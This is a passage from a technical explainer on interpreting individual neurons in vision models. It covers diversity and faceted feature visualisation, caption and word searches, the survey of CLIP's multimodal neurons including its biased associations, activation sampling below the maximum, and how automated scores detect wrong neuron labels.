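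Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these differences come from the neuron or are left over from the starting image. They blended two photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started a search from each blend. The results usually showed one facet or the other and rarely a hybrid, which suggests that these output neurons behave more like the maximum than the sum. But the starting image didn't always determine the facet. Searches that began from stuffed or sliced peppers ended with whole ones, and for one neuron inside the network, searches that began from a photocopier and a truck both ended with a yellow dog.

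Nguyen and colleagues could not explain why the stuffed peppers disappeared. The neuron may not respond to stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common in the training photographs that searches starting nearby end at them. A facet missing from the results may therefore still excite the neuron. The number of pictures also doesn't show how many facets the neuron responds to, because the researchers set the number of clusters by hand.

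The photographs also limit what the method can find. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts a unit responds to, likewise starts by collecting the image patches that excite the unit most. It acknowledges that the choice of image collection determines which concepts it can find.

### Rewarding differences within a batch

Another approach is to optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* does this by recording, for each image, how strongly each pair of channels fires at the same positions, and penalising images whose records are alike. For one neuron, the image optimised without this penalty had eyes and downward curves, which wrongly suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. With the penalty, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the texture of fur instead.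 The dataset examples broadly supported this, and one was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

*Feature Visualization* warns that the reward can also make details appear that have nothing to do with the neuron, such as eyes. For a neuron that responds to balls, the reward produced several types of ball but did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

In 2018, Cadena, Weis and colleagues explained in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* why repeated searches from random noise can miss most of what excites a neuron. Their example is the complex cell, a type of cell in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever the dark and light bands fall. In their model of such a cell, the activation stays above 80% of its maximum for every position of the bands, but one position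 excites it slightly more than the rest. Four out of six random starts ended at that position, which is the true maximum, but the resulting images don't show that the position hardly matters.

They therefore optimised a batch of images *x*₁ to *x*ₙ together, maximising

Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) + *α* Σᵢ log *P*(*x*ᵢ) + *λ* min *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The first sum adds up the activations. *P* is the probability of an image according to a model trained on photographs, so the middle term favours natural-looking images. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured by their activations in the preceding layer. *α* and *λ* set the weights of the middle and last terms.

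Cadena and colleagues used the smallest distance because a large average distance doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose six striped images can differ only in the position of their bands, measured as an angle around a circle. If three are at 0° and three at 180°, the average angle between pairs is 108°. Six images spaced evenly around the circle also average 108°. But the smallest distance is 0° in the first batch and 60° in the second.

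A larger *λ* gives more variety but lower activations. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues took the largest *λ* that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum. In one early layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, this at least doubled the smallest distance for all 256 units and raised it about a hundredfold for some. Units in a copy of the network with random weights gained much less, so the tolerance to change comes from training. Nguyen and colleagues had seen no clear facets in the first two layers of CaffeNet, but their method relied on different starting points and did not reward variety.

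Cadena and colleagues chose the 90% threshold by looking at the pictures, and it affects which facets appear. In the grocery-store example with *f* = max(5*a*, 4*b*), a batch with one image of each facet has an average activation of 4.5, which is 90% of the maximum. If the shopfront reached only 3, the average would fall to 80%, and the threshold would rule out that pair. This could be a serious problem for a CLIP neuron that fires much more strongly for a face than for a written name.

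### Steering the search towards a theme

Goh and colleagues wanted to see particular facets of CLIP's neurons, such as faces or lettering. Chris Olah had developed a version of the diversity method, which Gabriel Goh turned into faceted feature visualisation. In this method, the researcher chooses a theme and the search looks for

*x*\* = argmax [ *f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w* · (*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*))) ]

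Here *g* is the part of the network from the image *x* to an intermediate layer, so *g*(*x*) is the list of that layer's activations. The function *f* now covers only the path from that layer to the neuron, and *f*(*g*(*x*)) is the neuron's activation, as in a plain search. The gradient ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) has one entry per activation in the intermediate layer instead of one per pixel. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the dot multiplies each entry of the result by its matching weight in *w* and adds up the products.

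The weights come from a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations in the intermediate layer. The researchers trained the probe to distinguish images of the theme from generic natural images. They used the face photographs in FairFace and Flickr-Faces-HQ for faces, and the scenes in SUN397 for architecture, interiors and nature. A text theme requires images of text. The probe learns what the theme looks like in general, without any information about the neuron under study.

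Three imaginary units in the intermediate layer show why the gradient matters. Unit 1 fires for masked faces, unit 2 for lettering and unit 3 for smiles. The neuron computes *f* = 4*g*₁ + 5*g*₂ and ignores smiles. The face probe has weights (1, 0, 3), because many of its training portraits show people smiling. To keep the example simple, let the search set the three activations directly, with a combined length of 1:

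| What the search maximises | Sum in the example | Best activations |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron alone | 4*g*₁ + 5*g*₂ | (0.62, 0.78, 0) |
| The neuron plus *w* · *g* | 5*g*₁ + 5*g*₂ + 3*g*₃ | (0.65, 0.65, 0.39) |
| The neuron plus *w* · (*g* ⊙ ∇*f*) | 8*g*₁ + 5*g*₂ | (0.85, 0.53, 0) |

A plain search produces mostly lettering. Adding the probe's score without the gradient adds a smile to the picture, even though smiles don't affect the neuron's activation. Including the gradient, which is (4, 5, 0), removes the smile unit's contribution and shifts the picture towards the masked face. The neuron's activation falls only from 6.4 to about 6.0.

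In this example, each unit's activation multiplied by its gradient exactly equals that unit's contribution to the neuron. In a deep network, the product only estimates the contribution. Goh and colleagues report that including it gives far better pictures, and they believe it filters out irrelevant activations. They give no measurements, so this rests on their judgement of the pictures.

VITAL's relevance weighting later offered some support for the idea. Görgün and colleagues examined an ear-detecting neuron in a ResNet-50. One channel in an earlier block was highly active on the background but was not relevant to the neuron, and the weighting kept the background out of the optimised picture. VITAL estimates relevance with a different formula, so this did not test the faceted objective itself.

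The main weakness of the faceted method is that someone has to choose the themes. OpenAI showed pictures for text, faces, logos, architecture, interiors and nature, and for a search with no theme. Some CLIP neurons also respond to maps of the world, which none of these themes covers. A facet can go unseen if no chosen theme covers it and the search without a theme produces an image of something else.

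A search with a face theme can also lead to the opposite mistake, because it returns a picture even for a neuron that barely responds to faces. Researchers therefore have to check how strongly the neuron responds to the picture or, preferably, to a set of face photographs. In their overview of CLIP's neurons, Goh and colleagues showed whichever plain or faceted picture best illustrated each one. This makes the overview easier to read, but it makes the neurons look tidier than they would if the pictures were chosen by a fixed rule.

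### Ranking pictures of words

CLIP's image side can recognise written words, so researchers can also find which words excite a neuron. Goh and colleagues drew English dictionary words as images, ran them through the image side and sorted them by the neuron's activation. This is the ordinary search for dataset examples, with pictures of words as the collection, so it needs neither gradients nor the text side. For example, "banana" and "lemon" are among the words that excite a neuron that responds to the colour yellow.

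Every neuron has five top words, even one that hardly responds to writing, so the ranking is only useful if the words' activations are also compared with those for photographs. The top words may also share spelling rather than meaning, since some CLIP neurons respond to endings such as "-ing".

Optimising an image sometimes reveals a word that is missing from the list used for ranking. One of the first pictures Goh and colleagues made for a neuron associated with South Africa contained the word "Imbewu". They had to look it up, and learned that it was the title of a South African television drama.

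### Searching for captions

The other text search uses CLIP's text side and looks for the caption that best matches a neuron. Goh and colleagues approximate CLIP's score for an image and a caption as

score ≈ *v*ᵀ*Wt* / (‖*v*‖ ‖*t*‖)

Here *v* lists the activations of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, one number per channel. The caption's vector is *t*, and *W* is a table of weights. The expression *v*ᵀ*Wt* is bilinear, meaning it is linear in *v* when the caption is fixed and in *t* when the image is fixed.

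To study one neuron, we set its entry in *v* to 1 and all the others to 0. The score is then the dot product of that neuron's row of *W* and *t*, divided by the length of *t*. The best caption is the one whose vector is closest in direction to the row, as with the best input for a first-layer neuron.

The formula is approximate because CLIP has an attention step after its last convolutional layer, which gives some positions in the image more weight than others. These weights depend on the image, so no fixed table can reproduce the step exactly. If every position had the same activations, the weights would not matter, and the step would be a fixed linear map plus a constant. Activations vary across real images, and Goh and colleagues concede that the approximation is somewhat extreme. For each of several emotion words, they took the neuron that the formula linked most strongly to the word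 and raised its activation while CLIP processed a blank image. The word's score went up each time. This supports the formula for the strongest links, but it doesn't test how accurate the scores are across ordinary photographs.

Finding the best caption is harder than finding the best image. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no word a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the search can't simply follow a gradient. Goh and colleagues used hill climbing, which changes the text and keeps the change if the score rises. For a neuron they had labelled "happy", one result was "love a smile like this !rohmatyrevolt". A "crying" neuron gave "sudden collapse crying dreacfd 7 studio #", and a "pout" neuron gave "silly pout craze xd # pafliesfaq".

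In each case the key word fits the label, and the text around it looks like fragments of social media posts. However, Goh and colleagues picked the captions they showed from a set of 28. Finding "crying" for the crying neuron probably isn't luck, but hand-picked examples can't show how often the search gives a sensible answer. OpenAI released text visualisations for every neuron in RN50x4, so other researchers could look beyond the chosen examples.

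Caption search and word ranking can give different results for the same neuron and both be correct. The ranking measures how strongly the neuron fires when a word appears in a picture. Caption search uses the weights after the neuron to estimate which captions the neuron's firing would favour. Even a neuron that never fires has a row in *W*, so caption search still returns a best caption for it. If all the weights in a neuron's row were zero, caption search could not rank the captions, but the word ranking would be unaffected.

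Later researchers, mostly working on language models, have tried to find more readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search for text that excites a chosen neuron and reads naturally. Their method keeps a range of prompts, from very fluent ones to ones that strongly excite the neuron, and drops any prompt that another beats on both counts. *ContextBench* (2025) describes the same trade-off in an earlier method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which excites chosen neurons effectively but does nothing to keep the text fluent.

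In DEXTER's word search, Carnemolla and colleagues guard against lucky results by adopting a new word only if its average score over all the times it has come up beats the current best. A hill climber that compares single captions lacks this safeguard but needs it less, because CLIP gives a caption the same vector every time.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, describes a CLIP neuron's effect on the output as a combination of a few texts from a fixed pool, instead of composing a caption. The pool has entries such as "dog", "snowy" and "yellow". The descriptions are readable and can cover several facets at once, but like a ranking of words, they can only include texts from the pool.

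## What the search found inside CLIP

Goh and colleagues surveyed the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, concentrating on RN50x4, which has 2,560 neurons in that layer. They judged neurons by their feature visualisations, their dataset examples and the dictionary words that excited them most when drawn as images. They recorded which inputs go with high activations but, apart from a few checks, did not change activations to see what a neuron does.

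### How many neurons made sense

To estimate how many neurons a person can interpret, the researchers classified a sample of 50. They called 38 of them (76%) interpretable and nine (18%) polysemantic with interpretable facets. They could not yet interpret the other three (6%). With such a small sample, the 95% interval for the first figure is wide:

76% ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 76% ± 12%, or 64 to 88%

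The interval accounts only for chance in which neurons were sampled. It doesn't account for the possibility that the judges were too generous. Goh and colleagues judged the neurons themselves, and they don't describe any criteria for "interpretable" or any independent judges.

The 76% figure also has no comparison group. CLIP gives related images similar activations, so even a random direction through the layer (a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons) may have top images that seem to belong together. Goh and colleagues say that in their experience single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, but they did not measure the difference, so it's hard to know how impressive the figure is.

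OpenAI's researchers sorted a selection of neurons from all four CLIP models into families by hand, after looking at hundreds of inputs that activated them. The families include brands, holidays, religions, art styles, colours and fictional universes. Some neurons respond to how many copies of a thing are in the picture, and the researchers mention one that responds to signs of digital alteration.

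### Spider-Man and the emotions

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the best-known neuron in the survey, the Spider-Man neuron, while looking through dataset examples, not through activation maximisation. It responds to pictures of Spider-Man, the word "spider", real spiders, spider-themed icons, and heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films.

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's Spider-Man neuron with the Halle Berry neuron that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded in a human brain. The CLIP neuron looks considerably less specific, because it fires for villains and ordinary spiders, while the human neuron did not fire for other people dressed as Catwoman.

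The researchers also compared the CLIP neuron with one in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. This single comparison can't rule out multimodal neurons in older networks, and the researchers accept that some may exist undiscovered. An earlier version of CLIP, trained to predict captions word by word instead of matching them to images, seemed to have similar features. This suggests that learning from captions matters more than the contrastive loss.

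Few people have a neuron of their own in CLIP. The image side represents most people by a combination of neurons, often ones for related subjects. Jennifer Aniston, for example, excites a neuron for the television series *Friends*.

Dozens of neurons respond to signs of emotion, which may not match what the person in the picture feels. The surprise neuron fires for wide-eyed faces, even when most of the face is hidden, and for pictures of the text "OMG!" and "WTF". The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". Emotion neurons can also respond to body language and to animals' expressions.

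English has many more words for emotions than this layer has emotion neurons. To find out how CLIP represents the rest, Goh and colleagues used the weight table *W* from their caption search. For a caption such as "I feel bored", with vector *t*, the product *Wt* gives one weight for each neuron on the image side. They then fitted a model that keeps only the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion from the others. In this model, "bored" combines the neurons for relaxed and grumpy, "surprised" combines those for celebration and shock, and "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012.

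These sums are evidence about how the model uses the neurons, because they are based on the neurons' outgoing weights. They are also tidier than the raw results, since the researchers removed by hand any neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of neighbouring letters or words), and *W* itself is an approximation.

### Region neurons

A region neuron responds to many things connected with one part of the world, including the names of its countries and cities, its buildings, clothing and wildlife, well-known people from there, and faces of the most common ethnicity. Regions range in size from the US West Coast to the Northern Hemisphere, whose neuron responds to moose, bears and coniferous forest.

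The most convincing test used a world map without labels. A convolutional neuron produces a grid of activations, so the researchers could see where on the map it fired. Many region neurons fired over the right area, most strongly around distinctive coastlines such as the Gulf of Carpentaria in northern Australia. An unlabelled map has no words, faces or flags, so these neurons must also respond to the shape of the land. Neurons for small areas, such as New York, may not fire on a map of the whole world.

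Text in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese script also excites the matching region neurons. Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, so the script seems to serve as a clue to the place, much as a local building style does.

To estimate how many neurons are regional, the researchers listed the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, along with related adjectives, currencies and names for inhabitants. For 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5%, all five top words were on the list. In the other models, the share was between 2% and 4%.

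This test is strict enough to miss a Canada neuron with "hockey" among its top words, or a German one with "volkswagen". The researchers therefore grouped all the neurons by how many of their five words were geographic and estimated what share of each group was regional. A group of 100 neurons, for example, would add 20 to the total if they estimated that a fifth were regional. About 4% of all neurons were regional under a fairly conservative definition, and as many as 8% under a liberal one. The gap comes from borderline cases, such as polysemantic neurons with one regional facet.

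The strict count is the survey's most reliable number, because it covers every neuron and requires little judgement. Chance can't explain it, because if one dictionary word in twenty were geographic, five words picked at random would all be geographic only once in 3.2 million tries. However, the top words for a random direction may also be related to one another, so a fairer comparison would run the same test on 2,560 random directions.

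The regions that have their own neurons differ between models. Every model had an Australia neuron, but some had no UK neuron and seemed to cover the UK with a Europe neuron. Goh and colleagues suggest that results vary more when a region fits naturally into a larger one. They were surprised to find that RN50x4 has separate neurons for three parts of Africa. Still, only about 4% of its region neurons concern Africa, which has roughly 15% of the world's population. Some Western countries, by contrast, have neurons for their own sub-regions. The model may still be able to tell African countries apart by using combinations of neurons.

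Many more neurons are "secondarily regional", meaning they mainly respond to something else but fire weakly for part of a map. An entrepreneurship neuron fires for California, and a neuron for cold fires for the Arctic. A weak response to one map could be an accident, so the researchers recommend checking other maps and the names of places in the region.

### Topics rather than grandmothers

These neurons also fire, more weakly, for things associated with their main subject. A Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore reject the term "grandmother neurons", which implies that each neuron is reserved for one person or thing. They also avoid "concept neuron", which neuroscientists have used for similar cells, because they think it would tempt people to read too much into artificial neurons.

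"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" favours viewing each neuron as a visual version of a topic feature. Topic features come from word embeddings, which give words used in similar contexts similar vectors. We would expect CLIP's text side to learn such features. But training rewards matching vectors for images and captions, so either the text side must give these features up or the image side must develop its own versions.

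The researchers tested the comparison by making word embeddings from CLIP's image side. They drew each word as an image, recorded the activations and subtracted the average over many words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French", "Paris" and "Notre". In an older embedding trained on text alone, the nearest neighbours were other countries, such as Austria and Belgium. CLIP's neighbours tend to appear together with France rather than being the same kind of thing, as one would expect from a topic. But CLIP's list also included "Francis" and "Pairs", so these vectors partly reflect spelling.

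### Terrorism, immigration and other associations

A neuron that responds to whatever appears with a subject online will also respond to prejudices about that subject. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that fires for pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also for "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Another responds to both illegal immigration and Latin America. OpenAI lists a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

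OpenAI also describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, while the study describes a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East. If these are the same neuron, its name depends on which group of images the researcher treats as the main one.

The researchers compared the whole layer's vectors for images of words to check that the link between terrorism and Islam was not limited to one neuron. They used cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" scored 0.52, the highest value they found between "Terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror". The two words are spelled very differently, so spelling is unlikely to explain the score.

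Subtracting the average activation can greatly change how similar two words appear. Suppose two words have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number only reflects black letters on a white background. Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, although they differ in everything else. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. In CLIP, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" scored about 0.98 before the subtraction, but that score gives almost no information about their meaning.

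This check still used only pictures of words, but Janghorbani and de Melo (2023), in *Multi-Modal Bias*, used photographs. They collected 250 from Flickr for each of several religions, nationalities and other groups, and measured which pleasant and unpleasant words CLIP placed closest to them. "Terrorist" was the closest word for Arab nationality and the second closest, after "impoverished", for Islam. It was also among the closest words for Judaism, while the closest for Christianity were "saint" and "saintly". *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), an audit of four CLIP-based models, likewise found that CLIP associates Middle Eastern men with terrorism.

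Photographs of different groups differ in many ways, including dress, buildings and signs of wealth. To limit these differences, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cultural Counterfactuals*, used an image-editing model to put the same artificial person into real photographs of different settings. They made nearly 60,000 of these images and gave them to vision-language models that answer in text. Some of the models described a person shown in a mosque as a "terrorist". The association therefore still affects the output of some newer models, though the experiment doesn't show which neurons are responsible.

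The emotion sums contain other associations. "Accepted" includes a neuron for LGBT symbols, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture. Goh and colleagues call this use of sensitive subjects concerning, but they point out that a neuron for a sensitive subject does not necessarily make a model prejudiced. For example, one neuron responds to hate speech and sexual content, and might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it.

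### Labels from strong responses

The survey's labels are based mainly on the inputs that excite each neuron most. Goh and colleagues examined the full range of activations for only a few neurons, including ones they associated with Donald Trump, East Africa and mental illness, so the other labels describe only the top of each neuron's range.

The neurons on display are also a selection from the thousands in the four models. This hardly weakens claims that a kind of neuron exists, since a single Spider-Man neuron is enough to show that a network can have one. But the display can't be used to judge how common such neurons are or how cleanly a typical one responds. The only evidence on those questions is the sample of 50 and, for regions, the word count.

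The survey is more useful as a source of things to test. For example, one neuron responds to children's toys, children's drawings and words such as "mom". Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP might therefore treat parents differently when a child's drawing is visible in the background, a bias few people would have thought to look for. They did not test this idea, but the neurons' strong responses to written words led them to run an experiment in which they put misleading labels on objects.

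### Similar neurons in other models

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, applied activation maximisation to CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer. The method produced poor pictures for the attention parts of the network, which have 768 units per layer, and much better ones for the feed-forward layers, which expand each patch's vector to 3,072 numbers. For one unit, the optimised image looked like skulls and tombstones, and the dataset examples included zombies, skeletons and bloody weapons. Another unit responded to disco balls, loudspeakers and record players.

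Ghiasi and colleagues did not see such units in vision transformers trained only to classify images. But they picked their examples by hand and took their dataset examples from ImageNet photographs. The results suggest that the units respond to broad subjects, but not that they respond to the written words "death" or "music".

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) found counterparts of region neurons among CLIP's learned features, which are directions across many neurons. One feature responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. In DINOv2, an image model that learns without captions, the closest feature found also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but it responded most strongly to images of lamps.

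Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned about countries from captions. This is plausible and fits the earlier results, but CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different image collections. The lamps show why it helps to check the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, as well as those one hopes it will respond to.

In models that answer in text, researchers usually look for multimodal neurons in the language part, which receives the image as a series of vectors alongside the words. "Multimodal" then means that a neuron responds to a subject both in the image and in ordinary text, so the word does not have to appear in a picture. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes neurons of this kind that usually respond to matching concepts in both. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) found neurons in LLaVA,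 one such model, that are most active on the part of the image showing the corresponding noun.

Such neurons can occur even in a language model trained without images. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Schwettmann and colleagues connected an image encoder to a language model without changing the language model's weights. They found neurons in the language model that turn visual information into the matching words, and switching these neurons off affected the model's image captions.

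The closest later work on regions is Zhao, Choenni and colleagues' *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025). They asked three models questions in English about pictures from 25 cultures, defined mostly by country and language. They measured how often each neuron fired for each culture, then took the gap between its highest rate and the next highest. A neuron that fires 30% of the time for Indonesia and 22% for the next culture has a gap of 8 points. For each culture, they then switched off the 1% of neurons with the largest gaps and asked new questions.

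When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons for one culture, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points on questions about that culture and by an average of 0.6 points on questions about other cultures. Switching off a random 1% of neurons lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. Pangea gave similar results, but LLaVA lost only 1.4 points on the targeted culture and 0.6 on the others. In models of this size, 1% means thousands of neurons, so the results are little evidence about any single one. Zhao and colleagues also did not alter the image encoders, so their experiment can't show whether those encoders contain region neurons like CLIP's.

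## What neurons respond to below their maximum

Firings of the curve neuron in InceptionV1 become exponentially rarer as they get stronger, and Goh and colleagues note that neurons in general tend to show this pattern. A label based on the images that excite a neuron most may therefore not describe the images that usually make it fire. If the pattern is exactly exponential and the average firing has strength *s*, a fraction e^(−*t*/*s*) of firings are stronger than *t*, and they supply a fraction (1 + *t*/*s*)e^(−*t*/*s*) of the neuron's total activation. The strongest 0.1% of firings, those above about 6.9*s*, therefore supply only 0.8% of the total. The top handful of examples from a million images excite the neuron even more strongly.

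### Precision and recall of a label

A label's precision is the share of images making a neuron fire that also fit the label, and its recall is the share of images fitting the label that make the neuron fire.

Take the imaginary fire-engine neuron again, but let it miss some fire engines. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, 100 show fire engines. The neuron's activation is 40 for 20 of them, 12 for another 50 and zero for the remaining 30. It is also 12 for 950 other red things, and zero for everything else. The figures for the label "fire engine" depend on how strong an activation has to be to count as firing:

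| Counts as firing | Images | Fire engines among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Above 0 | 1,020 | 70 | 7% | 70% |

If all the fire engines are red, the label "red thing" has a precision of 100% at both thresholds and a recall of 97% across all activations above zero. It is the better description of the neuron, but someone looking only at the top 20 images, which are all fire engines, would not think of it.

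### Sampling every level of activation

Goh and colleagues examined three CLIP neurons across their whole range of activation, using a procedure that some of them had developed for curve detectors. They measured pre-activations, which can be negative, and divided the range into bands of equal width. They ran images like those in CLIP's training data through the model until they had the same number for every band. Filling the most extreme bands took millions of images. In a random sample of a few hundred, almost all the images would have had activations near zero.

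A labeller then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one excited the neuron, because knowing that the neuron fired strongly may make a labeller more inclined to see its supposed subject in ambiguous images. The share of images in an activation band that fall in a category estimates the probability of that category at that level of activation.

Some sources of bias remain in this procedure. The labeller chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind. According to the study, one researcher, Nick Cammarata, labelled the more than 1,500 images, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed with him.

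### The Donald Trump neuron

Trump is the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images for this neuron. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to him. The neuron responds strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and also responds to his political messages, such as "Make America Great Again" hats. It fires more weakly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

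"Donald Trump" is a precise label for the neuron's strongest activations, but few images produce them. If a neuron's average activation is near zero, at most one image in 900 (30²) can be 30 or more standard deviations from that average, whatever the shape of the distribution. The real share is probably far smaller.

The most negative pre-activations came from images of musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The researchers were surprised that images related to black and gay rights had such consistently negative values, but they had only four such images. They therefore searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten top results for each term without looking at their activations. These images reliably scored about three to six standard deviations below zero. Rainbow flags and photographs of King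 scored −4 or lower, while less specific pictures, such as one of teenagers raising their fists, were closer to zero.

This follow-up is good evidence that the effect is real, since it used new images to test a pattern first noticed in the old ones. It doesn't show that CLIP uses the neuron to recognise gay rights, because after the ReLU the neuron's output is the same for a rainbow flag as for a picture that has nothing to do with Trump. A flag can affect the output only by cancelling something else in the same picture that would otherwise make the neuron fire.

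### The East Africa and mental illness neurons

Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that they associated with East Africa. The neuron responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national associations, such as maps, television networks and the endings of web addresses. Medium-strength responses are much more common, and the images that produce them are mostly linked by the ethnicity of the people in them. The researchers suggest that this is because nearly every photograph of a person gives weak evidence about ethnicity, and therefore about region. A flag gives strong evidence, but few photographs contain one.

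A label based on the top images, such as "African national symbols", would hide that the neuron usually responds to people of African descent. That is a serious omission for anyone checking the model for racial bias. Even the regional label is uncertain, because the country name that excites this neuron most is "Ghana", which is in West Africa.

The images that produce the neuron's strongest negative values include many pictures of weapons, such as handguns and military vehicles. The researchers wonder whether this reflects Ghana's relatively high score on an index of peacefulness, but they didn't test the idea, and it seems far-fetched.

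The inputs that excite the mental illness neuron change more gradually as its activation falls. Words such as "depression", "anxiety", "therapy" and "psycho" excite it most. It fires more weakly for pictures of drugs, sad or stressed faces, and the names of negative emotions. Its activation is most negative for exercise, sport and music events, and also tends to be negative for photographs of pets and holidays. The label "negative states of mind" covers more of what makes the neuron fire than "mental illness" does, but it would be less precise for the strongest activations if it led us to expect every sad face there.

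The neuron's milder responses may matter more to how the model works than its strongest ones. In the researchers' analysis of emotion words, this neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", words people often use without meaning an illness.

For some other neurons, inputs that produce a weaker response are just poorer matches for the same feature. The response of CLIP's detector for the ending "-ing" seems to fall roughly with the number of letters that would have to change to produce that ending. The dataset examples that most excite such a neuron are a fair guide to the rest of its range, but there is no way to know which kind a neuron is without sampling that range.

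### Why the plots show precision but not recall

Each band in these plots shows the probability that an image belongs to a category, given the neuron's activation. The bands therefore don't measure recall, which is the probability that an image in the category activates the neuron strongly.

Suppose we sample 20 images from each level of the imaginary fire-engine neuron. All 20 images at the top level show fire engines, and we expect one at the middle level, where 50 of the 1,000 images do. The 30 fire engines that don't activate the neuron are among 8,980 images with an activation of zero, so a sample of 20 has a 94% chance of containing none of them. The plot would then look the same as if every fire engine activated the neuron.

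We could calculate recall by multiplying the share of fire engines at each activation level by the number of images at that level. But the result depends on whether the share at zero activation is 0.3% or 0%, and distinguishing the two takes a sample of many hundreds of images. A rare subject in a collection of millions would require a much larger sample.

It is easier to choose a category first and then measure how the neuron responds to it. Goh and colleagues did this for the Trump neuron by searching Google Images for 11 public figures "giving a speech at a microphone". They removed pictures that did not show the person's face clearly and compared the neuron's median activation for each person. The median was highest for Trump, and the researchers thought the others matched an informal sense of how closely each person is associated with him.

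This experiment shows that the neuron responds to typical clear photographs of Trump speaking, which the bands could not show. It gives no recall figure for cartoons of him or for his written name. The researchers acknowledge that an image search may return an unrepresentative sample of a category.

### Which scores notice a wrong label

Researchers now often have a language model write a label for every neuron and then score the labels automatically. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether the scores would notice a bad label. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires only for pets and six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the table, "overlap" is the number of images that both fit the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of these:

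| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't separate "pet" from "animal", and recall can't separate it from "dog" or "cat". Only overlap picks out the right label. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. The tables here keep to the CLIP study's usage.)

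They turned this into two tests for 18 scores. For a label that is too narrow, they took the correct label for a neuron and randomly removed it from half the inputs that had it. For a label that is too broad, they added it to random other inputs until twice as many had it. Either change should lower the score. They counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a score if it dropped for more than 90% of neurons in every test. They ran the tests on image classifiers and language models, and on idealised neurons that match a label perfectly. For real networks, the share of neurons for which each score dropped was:

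| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the neuron agree. It is a poor measure of how well a label fits because most neurons rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires for 50 images out of 100,000 and has a perfect label. Broadening the label to cover twice as many images adds 50 mistakes, but accuracy only falls from 100% to 99.95%, which is too small a drop to count. Overlap, by contrast, falls from 1 to 0.5.

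Correlation compares the label with the size of the activations, and it works well on an even sample of inputs. To save effort, many studies instead take half the inputs from the neuron's strongest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. In the example with 50 mistakes, the 25 random images would have about a 1% chance of including any of them, so a label that is far too broad would usually look perfect.

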